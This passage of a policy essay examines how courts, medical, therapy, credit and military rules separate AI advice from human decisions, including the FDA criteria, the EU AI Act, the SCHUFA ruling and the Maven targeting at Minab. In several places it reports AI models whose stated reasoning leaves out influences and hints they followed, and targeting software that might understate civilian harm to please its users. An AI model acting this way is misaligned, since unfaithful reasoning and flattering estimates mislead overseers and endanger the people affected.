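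Rubel and colleagues contrast this with the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin judge sentenced him in the maximum range after referring to his high risk score from a program called COMPAS. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had also given independent reasons, but it barred courts from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think the ruling avoided laundering by keeping responsibility with the trial court. They concede, however, that the judge might have been *confabulating*, meaning that he sincerely gave his own reasons for a conclusion the score had suggested.

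Language models weaken the Wisconsin safeguard because a judge who needs independent reasons for a sentence can now get several in seconds. The deception would also be the reverse of Houston's, where the school district cited its software to explain the dismissals. A judge can sign AI-written reasons without mentioning the software at all. In Kentucky, by contrast, a recommendation could protect judges from blame only if people knew about it.

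Defenders of machine-written reasons can reply that using a chatbot leaves a record. Unlike a hunch, a saved chatbot session shows what an official asked, when they asked it and what they changed in the answer. The hospital director might have typed "Which plan is best?" or "Write a case for staying put." Both prompts could produce the same memo, and only the log would show whether the director had asked for advice or for a defence of staying put.

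Auditors can also experiment on a model in a way they can't on an official. They can change an applicant's name or age, run the case again and see whether the answer changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* found influences on models' answers that their reasoning didn't mention, so such tests can catch ones that auditors would miss if they only read the reasons.

The reply holds only if the log includes the prompts as well as the finished text, someone other than the official keeps it, and an auditor can use the same version of the model. Houston had records of its teachers' scores, but they were little use to a teacher who could neither check a score nor get it corrected. Even a log that meets these conditions would not show what the official had decided before opening the chatbot.

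### What judges may use AI for

Court rules differ on how much of the reasoning AI may do and on whether anyone outside the court will find out.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as "high-risk" if it helps judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Courts may use such systems, but these must meet requirements that include human oversight and record-keeping. The high-risk category excludes narrow procedural or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, as well as purely ancillary administrative work, such as removing names from judgments or handling communication between staff. Under the Act's preamble, final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity". Software that only interprets evidence for a judge can still be high-risk, so the Act's line differs from the one between analysing and proposing.

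The High Court of the Indian state of Kerala set stricter rules for its district courts in July 2025. Judges may not use AI to reach findings, reliefs, orders or judgments "under any circumstances", according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. BOOM's *AI Can Assist, Not Decide* reports that the ban covers drafting orders with tools such as ChatGPT, but staff may use approved tools for supervised administrative work. Courts must keep detailed logs of the tools they use and how people verified the output, Storyboard18 reported in *No AI Verdicts* (2025).

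England and Wales rely more on the judge's discretion. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising long texts, preparing presentations and administrative work as potentially useful. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for legal research that the judge can't verify independently. Judges must read the underlying documents themselves and are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. The guidance doesn't expressly ban AI-drafted passages in a judgment, and it allows generative AI as a "secondary tool".

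In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion endorsing AI software that helps generate legal documents, which include judgments. Under the opinion, AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, its output is for reference only, and the judge is responsible for the result.

| Rules | Main permitted uses | Limit on AI reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Ancillary administration, and help with facts and law under high-risk requirements | A person must make the final decision |
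| Kerala district courts | Supervised administrative work with approved tools | No AI for findings, orders or judgments |
| England and Wales | Summaries, presentations and administration | Legal analysis not recommended, but no express ban on drafting |
| China | Help with research and with drafting legal documents | AI may not replace the judge's decision |

Kerala's ban most directly protects the discipline of writing reasons, because judges have to write the reasons themselves. The Chinese approach depends on judges reading a finished draft critically.

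The English position may also be shifting. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, commits the judiciary to AI that will "support but not replace" judicial decisions. The Ministry of Justice plans to test AI that analyses case material and does legal research for Crown Court judges, according to the Scottish Legal News article *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. Those are close to the two tasks the guidance advises against, although a purpose-built tool might avoid some of the faults of public chatbots.

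The English rules are weakest against laundering on disclosure, because judges have no general duty to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, has recommended that experts declare when they have used AI to prepare a report, as Legal Futures reported in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Under the same proposal, the judge could use AI to summarise that report without telling the parties.

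## How civilian law separates support from decision

Lawmakers have had to set limits on AI advice while researchers still disagree about how much it sways people. The resulting laws use two kinds of test, and most combine them. An *output test* depends on what the software produces, such as a list of treatments or a single diagnosis. An *influence test* depends on how far that output determines the result. Output tests suit people who divide AI's work into analysis and proposals, but those who think this division overlooks what matters are better served by influence tests.

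A system that fails one of these tests is seldom banned. In the US, medical software that fails becomes a regulated device, which may need government clearance before sale. In the EU, a system that fails may have to meet safety and record-keeping requirements, or the people it affects may gain rights to an explanation and a human review.

### The FDA's four criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some software that advises health professionals out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of that law. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four criteria:

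1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets those professionals review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

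The first two criteria concern what goes into the software. To avoid being classed as a device, it may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while continuous readings from a glucose monitor count as a pattern. As a result, software that only measures a lump on a scan is a device, but software that reads a patient's record and ranks treatments for glaucoma may not be. Someone who wanted AI to stop at analysis would reverse these classifications. The FDA makes this distinction partly because it had regulated image-reading software for many years before the Cures Act.

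The third criterion concerns the software's output. Software can give a list of options, including a ranked one, such as treatments for an irregular heart rhythm in order of priority, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". The FDA therefore lets unregulated software recommend treatments, provided the doctor normally sees more than one.

The fourth criterion is closer to an influence test. The FDA suggests that makers meet it by identifying the intended patients and the required data, explaining in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and pointing out missing or unexpected data about the individual patient. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because doctors are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning, and the FDA notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. The sepsis prototypes could fail for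 this reason if doctors used them to choose emergency treatment.

But this criterion depends on what the maker intends and discloses, and doctors may not behave as intended. In the experiment where a language model cited sources for its answers, doctors could review the basis for a wrong answer and still often gave up a correct one. A maker could follow all the FDA's suggestions and still sell software that busy doctors rely on heavily.

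### When only one option is appropriate

The FDA used to apply the third criterion more strictly. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the agency's 2022 guidance, which treated software as a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency put significant weight on the plural "recommendations" in the statute. Developers seemed to need to offer a list of options in every situation, even when only one made clinical sense.

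Critics complained that the rule forced developers to build what another law firm, Frier Levitt, calls "artificial choice" into their tools. If guidelines clearly favour one drug for a patient's infection, a developer could add two worse drugs to the list and put the favoured one first. The software would then meet the third criterion, although it would influence the doctor much as before. The extra drugs would probably matter only to doctors who wasted time on them or prescribed one.

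In January 2026 the FDA responded with *enforcement discretion*, meaning it does not intend to enforce device rules in certain cases. The policy covers software that gives one recommendation when "only one option is clinically appropriate", if it meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw its discretion, so a developer who relies on it has less security than one whose software meets the third criterion.

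The FDA's examples show how small changes can move a tool across the line.

| Type of software | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA still regulates it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart risk | Predicts future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Antibiotics | Recommends one drug from the patient's symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
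| Back pain | Assigns a patient with chronic pain to one course of care | Does so for acute pain after an injury |
| Radiology reports | Summarises the radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |

Both heart-risk tools could show the doctor the same percentage, but the FDA treats them differently because one prediction requires urgent action. Even its policy on single outputs therefore depends partly on how people will use them. Gonzalez and Newberger complain that developers cannot tell at what point between 24 hours and the distant future the FDA draws the line.

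A bigger gap, noted in a National Law Review article, is that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. In practice the developer must judge first, because the policy lets it sell the software without asking the FDA. The agency could disagree later, but by then doctors might have used the software on thousands of patients.

The examples leave developers wide discretion. One covers diagnoses where the alternatives are "highly improbable" but gives no probability threshold. The back-pain tool chooses between options such as conservative treatment and referral to a surgeon, and reasonable doctors could disagree about which a particular patient needs. In another example, a tool recommends a treatment plan for cognitive impairment based partly on the patient's preferences. If preferences can change the plan, more than one plan must be medically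 reasonable.

The judgement that only one option is appropriate can also hide a choice about how to weigh one benefit against another. For a frail 85-year-old with a tumour, surgery might extend life, while comfort care might make the remaining time better. A developer who programs the software to treat surgery as the only appropriate option has decided how much comfort the patient should give up for extra months. Under the policy, software perversely looks more eligible for the exception the more confidently it rules out the alternatives. The FDA could reduce this risk by asking developers to name an independent guideline that rules out each alternative. Where professional bodies disagreed, the software would have to show a list of options.

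### Illinois's law on AI in therapy

Illinois regulates AI in therapy according to the task it performs. The state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act gives licensed professionals more room to use AI than news outlets suggested when they widely described it as a ban on AI therapy.

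Therapists may use AI for *administrative support*, such as scheduling, billing and writing logistical messages that contain no therapeutic advice. They may also use it for *supplementary support*, which includes keeping therapy notes, tracking progress in anonymised data and finding outside services for clients. If AI helps with a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice and give consent. The therapist remains responsible for everything the AI produces.

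The Act forbids therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions and mental states. It forbids them to let AI generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans only "without review and approval by the licensed professional", which implies that AI may generate them with that approval. This is not certain, because the Act does not include treatment plans in its examples of administrative or supplementary support, although neither list is exhaustive.

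The Illinois Act bans AI from detecting emotions in therapy, even if a therapist checks every result, but it apparently allows AI to write a treatment plan if a therapist approves it. Like the FDA's rule on medical images, the Act treats one kind of analysis as more dangerous than many proposals.

An inspector can easily check the approval rule by looking for a therapist's signature on the plan, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. But the Act sets no minimum time or method for the review. A therapist can sign a machine-written plan after reading it for 20 seconds, so how well the rule protects clients depends on how carefully the therapist reads.

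### Material influence under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts, and classifies systems intended for those uses as high-risk. Their makers must meet requirements for accuracy and human oversight, among others. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

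A system qualifies only if it carries out one of four kinds of task, which narrows what would otherwise be a broad influence test. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a developer can't avoid the high-risk classification by showing in some other way that its system is low-risk, and give examples of systems that do and don't qualify.

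| Exempt task | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Ranking documents, hiding some or labelling them "less useful" |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Checking a plan and supplying a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Evaluating the personal characteristics of recruiters while checking their decisions |
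| Preparing for an assessment | Finding legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Evaluating the claim or recommending an outcome |

The last row treats case-specific analysis the same way as recommendations. A tool is preparatory if it supplies general information, but not if it gives a "specific recommendation or evaluation of the case". A program that reported to a benefits official only that a claimant's story seemed unreliable would therefore not count as preparatory, even if the official made the entire decision. People who think analysis already shapes decisions should find this rule more convincing than a ban on recommendations alone.

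Summaries are harder to classify. A program that condenses a claimant's 80-page file need not evaluate the claim, but it chooses which facts the official sees first. The Act's preamble says that a preparatory task should have a very low impact on the assessment that follows. Given the finding that language models often state research results too broadly, some summaries may not meet that standard.

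The second row matters for anyone who wants AI to challenge a person's view. Software could be exempt if it finds a contradiction in an official's finished decision, but not if it offers a substantially different decision. A developer of a devil's advocate tool for high-risk uses would therefore have a reason to limit it to objections. That would leave people to come up with the alternatives, but the tool might be less helpful to an official who had overlooked the best one.

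Adding a human doesn't exempt a system. The European Commission explains that human involvement matters only as evidence that a task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to completed work. Developers also can't gain an exemption by splitting one influential system into several harmless-looking parts, because authorities will assess the parts together. A system that profiles people is never exempt. *Profiling* means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person's life or character, such as reliability or financial situation.

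As in the US, the developer makes the first judgement, but a European developer claiming an exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask for the reasons and impose penalties if the developer misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Developers can still make self-serving judgements, but inspectors can start from the written reasons when they investigate.

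The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took public comments until 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. In July, FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still listed the final version among the Commission's remaining tasks.

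The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards developers need. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. Models of AI systems already on the market when the rules begin will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

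The Act also leaves out many important decisions. The hospital director's software, which ranks evacuation plans, would probably not fall under any listed use. Software that decided which patients most urgently needed an ambulance might be covered, because the list includes emergency triage. Ranking evacuation plans could affect more lives, but it doesn't involve assessing individual patients.

### When a score counts as the decision

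EU privacy law already applies a stricter influence test, which comes from a case against SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a bank a score for a woman known in court as OQ, and the bank refused her a loan. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

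This was the usual defence of analytical support. It mattered because the privacy law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. If the bank's refusal was the only decision, SCHUFA's score fell outside that right.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected the argument (case C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, but the Court found that SCHUFA had much of the real authority.

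The Court was also worried about a gap in people's protection. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed not to have decided anything, and the bank that made the decision couldn't explain the score. Without the ruling, OQ could have been left without an explanation from either company.

A score that counts as a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. These rights could help someone whose low score came from another person's unpaid bill.

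The ruling left open what counts as "strongly", and two prominent cases from 2025 do little to clarify it. One is CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet over her phone contract. Years before the 2025 ruling in her case, an Austrian court had found that the company owed her more information. Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing further, and the city authority in Vienna refused to enforce the decision because it thought the company had done enough. CK then had to go back to court.

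In the other case, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company failed to explain the rejections properly when the customers asked. Because the software had made the decisions without human involvement, the commissioner didn't need to assess how much a person had relied on it.

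Both cases began with people who had already lost something and knew enough to complain. An applicant who accepts a refusal without asking why seldom triggers an investigation, even if the same score has led to hundreds of other refusals.

### A ranked shortlist of loan applicants

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications for 200 consumer loans. A credit agency's software predicts how likely each applicant is to repay, ranks them and sends the top 300 to a loan officer, who reads those files and approves 200. A person has approved every loan but made only 100 of the 800 refusals. No person reviewed the other 700 applications.

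The FDA and Illinois don't regulate lending, but a financial regulator could borrow their tests.

| Test | What it examines | Result for the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's third criterion, if it applied to loans | Whether the user gets a list or a single answer | Passes as a prioritised list |
| Illinois's approval rule, if it applied to loans | Whether a professional approves each recommendation | Passes for the 300, but fails for the 700 if leaving them out counts as a recommendation |
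| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system's purpose and task | High-risk, with no exemption |
| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the lender relies on the score | Automated decision for the 700, and depends on the officer for the 300 |

The FDA's test gives the weakest protection because it classifies the output by what the user sees. The officer sees 300 options ranked by merit, but for the applicant in 301st place, the same output is a single negative answer. The FDA's fourth criterion would help more, since the officer cannot review the reasons for refusals that never appear on the screen.

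The AI Act gives the clearest result. It lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and the European Commission expects a credit score to count whether it is a number, a ranking or a label. Ranking applicants is not a narrow procedural task, and predicting repayment is too specific to be preparatory. The software also profiles the applicants, which would rule out an exemption anyway. The software would still be high-risk if the officer read all 1,000 files carefully.

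Small changes to the bank's business could reverse this result. Under the draft guidelines, software that assessed only companies would fall outside the credit rule, and so would software used only for holiday loans, which the Commission doesn't consider essential. The output and its influence on the officer could be the same in each case, but the Act's test of influence comes only after its test of what the decision is about.

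How the SCHUFA ruling applies depends on what the bank does with the score. For the 700, the bank follows the ranking without any human judgement, so it seems to draw on the score as strongly as it could. For the 300, a court would have to determine how the officer used the ranking. Frequent agreement isn't enough to prove reliance, because a careful officer and an accurate program will often reach the same answer independently.

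One way to find out would be to have officers judge some files with the ranking hidden and similar files with it visible. The regulator could then estimate what share of their disagreements with the software disappeared:

influence = (agreement with ranking visible − agreement with ranking hidden) / (1 − agreement with ranking hidden)

If officers agree with the software in 80% of cases when they can't see the ranking and 95% when they can, the influence is 0.15 / 0.20, or 75%. At a second bank, where agreement rises from 80% to 84%, it is 20%. The formula assumes the ranking rarely makes officers disagree with the software when they would otherwise have agreed. It is not a legal standard, so a court would still have to decide whether 75% was strong reliance and 20% was not.

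Output tests are much easier to check in advance. A regulator can look at a screen before anyone uses it and see whether it shows one name or several, but can't tell from the screen whether only one option is appropriate, which some tests depend on. The AI Act's test is also fairly easy to check in advance because it relies on the system's stated purpose and task. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the credit agency may not know its own legal position, because if it sells the same ranking to the two banks in the example, its score might be an automated decision at one and a piece of information at the other.

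Influence tests are harder to evade than a rule against rankings. The developer could get around such a rule by showing the 300 names in alphabetical order, but the other 700 would still have no chance of a loan. The change would make no difference under the SCHUFA ruling, because the bank would rely just as heavily on the software to exclude them. Nor would it matter under the AI Act, because the software would still evaluate creditworthiness.

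But influence tests can be evaded. The bank could tell the officer to open each of the 700 rejected files for ten seconds and click "refuse", which would create a record of 700 human decisions in just under two hours. An inspector would probably notice this from the time spent on each file, but not from a count of signatures. To enforce an influence test, a regulator would therefore need records of how long people spent on each case and how often they overruled the software, as well as their final decisions.

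## How armed forces and nuclear states set the limit

Military rules on AI mostly concern machines that apply force. They set out whether a weapon may pick and attack a target by itself and how much control people must keep over it. A program that ranks a thousand targets for an officer to approve applies no force, so most of these rules don't cover it.

The history of the debate explains much of this. Governments have argued for years at the United Nations about autonomous weapons, which are a clear and dramatic example of machines that kill. Diplomats turned to decision-support systems much later, after reports that armies were using them in Gaza and Ukraine.

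### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

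Suppose a program finds a truck in satellite images, puts it at the top of a list, and suggests a bomb to use on it. An officer then clicks "approve". Under the directive, the officer selected the target, and the program isn't a weapon.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a critical gap. They think policymakers have assumed that such software preserves human judgement, and have therefore neglected it. In their view, the software "structure[s] the decision space before the human enters it".

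In one illustration, a system ranks targets and gives a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already nearby. The system offers one but warns that the available bomb has a larger blast radius. The officers weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. People make every choice in this example, using information that comes almost entirely from the software.

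Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several ways such a system could go wrong. It might learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, or understate civilian harm because its users want to go ahead. An enemy might feed it false sensor data. They say these faults have appeared in experiments with advanced models and could plausibly affect military systems.

They don't propose banning recommendations. They would extend the directive to decision-support systems and name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. People would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and lawyers would have to review the software as a "means or method of warfare". They also want more testing, better training and purchasing standards that require readable and faithful records of a model's reasoning. Suppliers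 may struggle to promise faithful records, because models in Mehta's tests often left out the hints they had followed.

Reviewing every one of 1,000 targets for half an hour at each of four stages would take 2,000 hours, or a day's work for about 170 people on twelve-hour shifts. An army could spread that work over the months before a planned campaign, but it could not fit it into an afternoon while the enemy keeps moving.

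Congress had taken up part of the problem before the memo appeared. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. A commander could use such a framework to learn how often a model makes mistakes. A rule on how closely an officer must look at a target would have to come from somewhere else, such as the revised directive that Rosen and Anderson-Samways want.

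### Software that finds targets and weapons that hit them

Extending the rules for autonomous weapons to decision-support systems may not work, because the two kinds of system cause harm in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare them in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons act only in the third phase, while decision-support systems can work in all four, although Blanchard and Bruun think using them to set goals is still more an aspiration than a reality.

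If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes it and acts. The expected number of mistaken attacks is roughly

N · f · a

where N is the number of targets the system handles, f is the share it misidentifies and a is the share of those mistakes that lead to an attack. For an autonomous weapon, a is close to 1. For decision support, it depends on the people.

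Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autonomous weapon engages 50 targets and misidentifies 2% of them, which leads to one mistaken attack. A decision-support system with the same error rate proposes 1,000 targets, and its users catch half of the mistakes, which leaves ten mistaken attacks. The human check halved the mistakes, but the system handled twenty times as many targets. It also found far more real targets, and a staff working by hand would have made mistakes too, so the total alone isn't a reason to reject the software. But the example shows why a rule that only keeps a person between the machine and the weapon can't limit the total harm.

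The boundary between the two kinds of system can also depend on the mode in use. In manual mode, the operator of the Patriot air defence system decides whether to fire, but in "auto-fire" mode the system engages the target itself. Blanchard and Bruun therefore suggest that policymakers consider how a force configures and commands a system, as well as what the system is.

They set out three choices for governments: add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no special approach. They think the evidence could justify any of these, but recommend that states consider whether separate talks are needed. Adding decision support to the existing talks would use diplomats' existing expertise, but it might also steer them towards remedies such as kill switches, which don't help when an officer believes a false report.

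### Software that judges whether civilian harm is excessive

The law of war already limits attacks, whether a person or a machine fires. Under the rule of *proportionality*, an attack is unlawful if its expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The commander must judge this beforehand, using the information reasonably available.

One legal scholar has proposed dividing the software that might help with this judgement into two types. *Recommendation systems* would predict whether an attack is proportionate, while *information systems* would supply usable intelligence, such as how many civilians are in a building. This division is close to the line between proposing and analytical support, applied to a single legal question.

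The scholar thinks that recommendation systems are unfit for the purpose, for three reasons:

- Proportionality depends on the particular case, but a trained model judges a case by its resemblance to others.
- Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The law relies on what a reasonable military commander would decide, and commanders learn this from experience, training and the institutions they serve in.
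- The judgement involves valuing human life, which the scholar thinks a machine can't do because it is neither sentient nor mortal.

The lack of a common unit is the same problem as the hospital director's *w*. To classify an attack as proportionate, software needs a rate for weighing civilian deaths against a military gain, such as destroying a radar station. Some lawyers reply that armed forces could program a conservative limit on civilian harm in advance. People would then have set the rate, but before they knew what the radar station was protecting or who lived beside it.

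The objection about particular cases has weakened since the scholar wrote. It was aimed at models that match patterns in data, whereas a current language model can read a description of one attack and respond to its details. Better models don't answer the objection about valuing life, which is about what kind of being should make the judgement. That objection won't persuade someone who cares only about how many civilians survive. The scholar replies that the law requires a certain quality of decision-making as well as certain results.

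Information systems get only qualified approval. War changes quickly, so a model trained on last year's fighting may fail in this year's. A program that counts civilians also has to classify people as civilians or fighters. If its training data came from strikes that treated men of a certain age carrying weapons as fighters, it may leave similar men out of the civilian count. Even a careful commander would then be relying on a number based on a doubtful legal judgement.

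### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from governments to protect people in armed conflict, also reserves legal judgements for people. Its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* states that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether the object is a military target, though they may use software to do so. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and the ICRC accepts these estimates as one source of information for the commander.

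The ICRC bases its limit on how people use software's output, not on whether the software provides information or recommendations. Nobody may rely on AI output as the only basis for a legal assessment, and users must check it against all other intelligence reasonably available. The ICRC calls a commander who attacks solely on the basis of the output a "human rubber stamp". This is an influence test, with the usual weakness that an outsider can't easily see what persuaded a commander.

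Several of the ICRC's recommendations would produce evidence that an outsider could examine. The ICRC says armed forces should review, after an operation, how people responded to the software, and suspend a system when they find problems. It also says they should keep up "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing down at certain points to think. It would rule out some uses, such as feeding AI-generated target profiles into weapons that attack people without further human intervention.

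### The military case for speed

Commanders who favour these systems argue that slow decisions also get people killed. Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI tools let American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", as quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). For example, a missile launcher that moves every hour is worth attacking only if staff can plan the attack within the hour.

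Planning a strike involves many steps that AI could shorten. Defense One (2026) describes how a commander asks for options and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, with a "no-strike" list for places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and other staff turn the results into a war plan and then into orders for aircrews. Cooper said AI can do in seconds some work that used to take hours or days. The Air Force's DASH-3 experiment also found large time savings, though in a simulation.

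AI could protect civilians too. The ICRC suggests software that tracks where civilians are and warns troops about them, or that recognises the emblems on hospitals and ambulances. AI could also help staff choose a weapon that destroys the target with less damage around it. Under the law of war, armed forces must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, so they may find it harder to justify skipping a precaution that AI has made easy.

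Much depends on what an army does with the time AI saves. A staff that prepares a target in ten minutes instead of an hour can spend the other fifty minutes checking it or preparing five more. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

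### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterward, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports, citing senior officials, that the Pentagon used Maven in the Iran campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. According to O'Connor, more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

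On the first day, 28 February 2026, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Bloomberg counted at least 123 dead children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to KEYT, an American television station. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. The United States is the only country in the war known to have them, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

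By late September, the military had not officially accepted responsibility or published its investigation. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, according to Egypt Independent. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure from Congress in July to release it. Most of what follows therefore comes from journalists and their unnamed sources.

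The best-supported cause is an outdated record. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a note. The note never reached commanders because the analyst's software had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry, which still described a naval facility. Newer satellite images showed extra walls and a separate entrance, but Semafor points out that reviewers who didn't compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the record.

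It is also unclear whether anyone carried out *target vetting*, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Accounts of the strike disagree mainly about the role of AI. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people and old data. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites a New York Times report that the attack did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that used Claude. In September, however, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review who listed overreliance on AI, outdated intelligence, old images and staff cuts among the causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report, but its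 headline puts the blame on AI alone.

These accounts can all be true. People could have created the false record, and a fast, AI-assisted process could have made it less likely that anyone would catch the error. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures without causing the original mistake. That is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it happened at Minab. The system's logs might, if they showed whether Maven displayed or ranked the school and how long anyone looked at the entry.

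As with the report about the Chinese ship, the fatal error was a false finding that people had little reason to question once it looked official. Neither a ban on AI recommendations nor a human-written target list based on the same entry would have corrected the database.

The repairs added more AI analysis. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information and must review planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official databases, and officials say it doesn't select or remove targets on its own.

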